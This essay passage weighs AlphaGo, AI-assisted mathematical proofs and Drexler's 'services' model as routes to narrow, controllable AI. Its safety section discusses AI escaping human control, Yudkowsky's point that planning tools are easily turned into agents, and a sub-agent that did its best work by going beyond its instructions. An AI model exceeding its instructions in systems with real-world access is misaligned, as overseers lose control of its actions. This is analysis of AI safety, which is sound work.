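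However, the comparison with AlphaGo Zero fails in one respect, because the proof depends on human knowledge, which AlphaGo Zero discarded. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Accumulated knowledge mattered a great deal, as Hanson would have expected, but Claude could use all of it at once, which no specialist can do.

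Hanson's main claim has held up less well. He doubted that a few simple tools would cover a wide range of tasks, but language models now handle far more tasks than AlphaGo Zero did. Still, the systems that produced these mathematical results were also combinations of a language model, coordinating software, a proof checker and often people. Mathematics can't resolve the part of their disagreement about how wide a range of tasks the same combination can handle without the proof checker.

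### Relying on narrow AI for safety

Some people hope to get the benefits of advanced AI without building a general agent that might escape human control. AlphaGo supports this hope for certain tasks. It became the best player in the world without any ability outside Go, and it could not have planned to resist its operators, because it could only place stones, pass or resign. AlphaFold suggests that narrow systems can also do work of great scientific value.

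Drexler extended the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence*, arguing that AI could develop as a large collection of services, each of which performs a limited task with limited time and resources. Some of the services would design and train others. Together they could do most useful work, even at a superhuman level, without any of them pursuing long-term goals of its own.

Drexler's proposal limits the tasks a system is given and need not limit what it knows. The August sub-agent was roughly this kind of service, since it ran on a very general model but had one task and a few hours to finish it. Someone worried about general AI might therefore accept a general model if each copy does a small job and then stops.

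AlphaGo offers little support for that version. Its limits came from what it couldn't do, so they held regardless of its objective. A general model's limits come from its instructions, its training and the software around it, and any of these can fail. The sub-agent did its best work when it went beyond what its instructions suggested. Mathematicians welcome this when a proof checker will check the result, but it would be worrying in a system with access to a company's bank accounts.

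In 2021 Yudkowsky raised a related objection to AI that only makes plans for people to carry out. Connecting such a system's output to something that could act would turn it into an agent, so the planning part would be much the same in either case. He also asked which restricted set of questions would be useful enough to prevent a catastrophe without requiring a dangerous kind of mind to answer them. Gwern argues that agents will outperform tools, which would give companies a commercial reason to build agents.

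AlphaGo's success doesn't show that a narrow program could answer such questions, because they lack most of what made AlphaGo possible. Nobody has a simulator that predicts how governments will respond to a new policy, and the people affected can hide information, change their behaviour or invent new options. There may also never be a clear result. A narrow program could still help with parts of the work, such as finding flaws in software or checking proofs about how it behaves.

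But even a perfect proof checker depends on somebody writing the right statement to prove. For the Riemann hypothesis, number theorists had agreed on that statement long before Claude began. No one has written a comparable statement of what it means for a powerful AI system to be safe.
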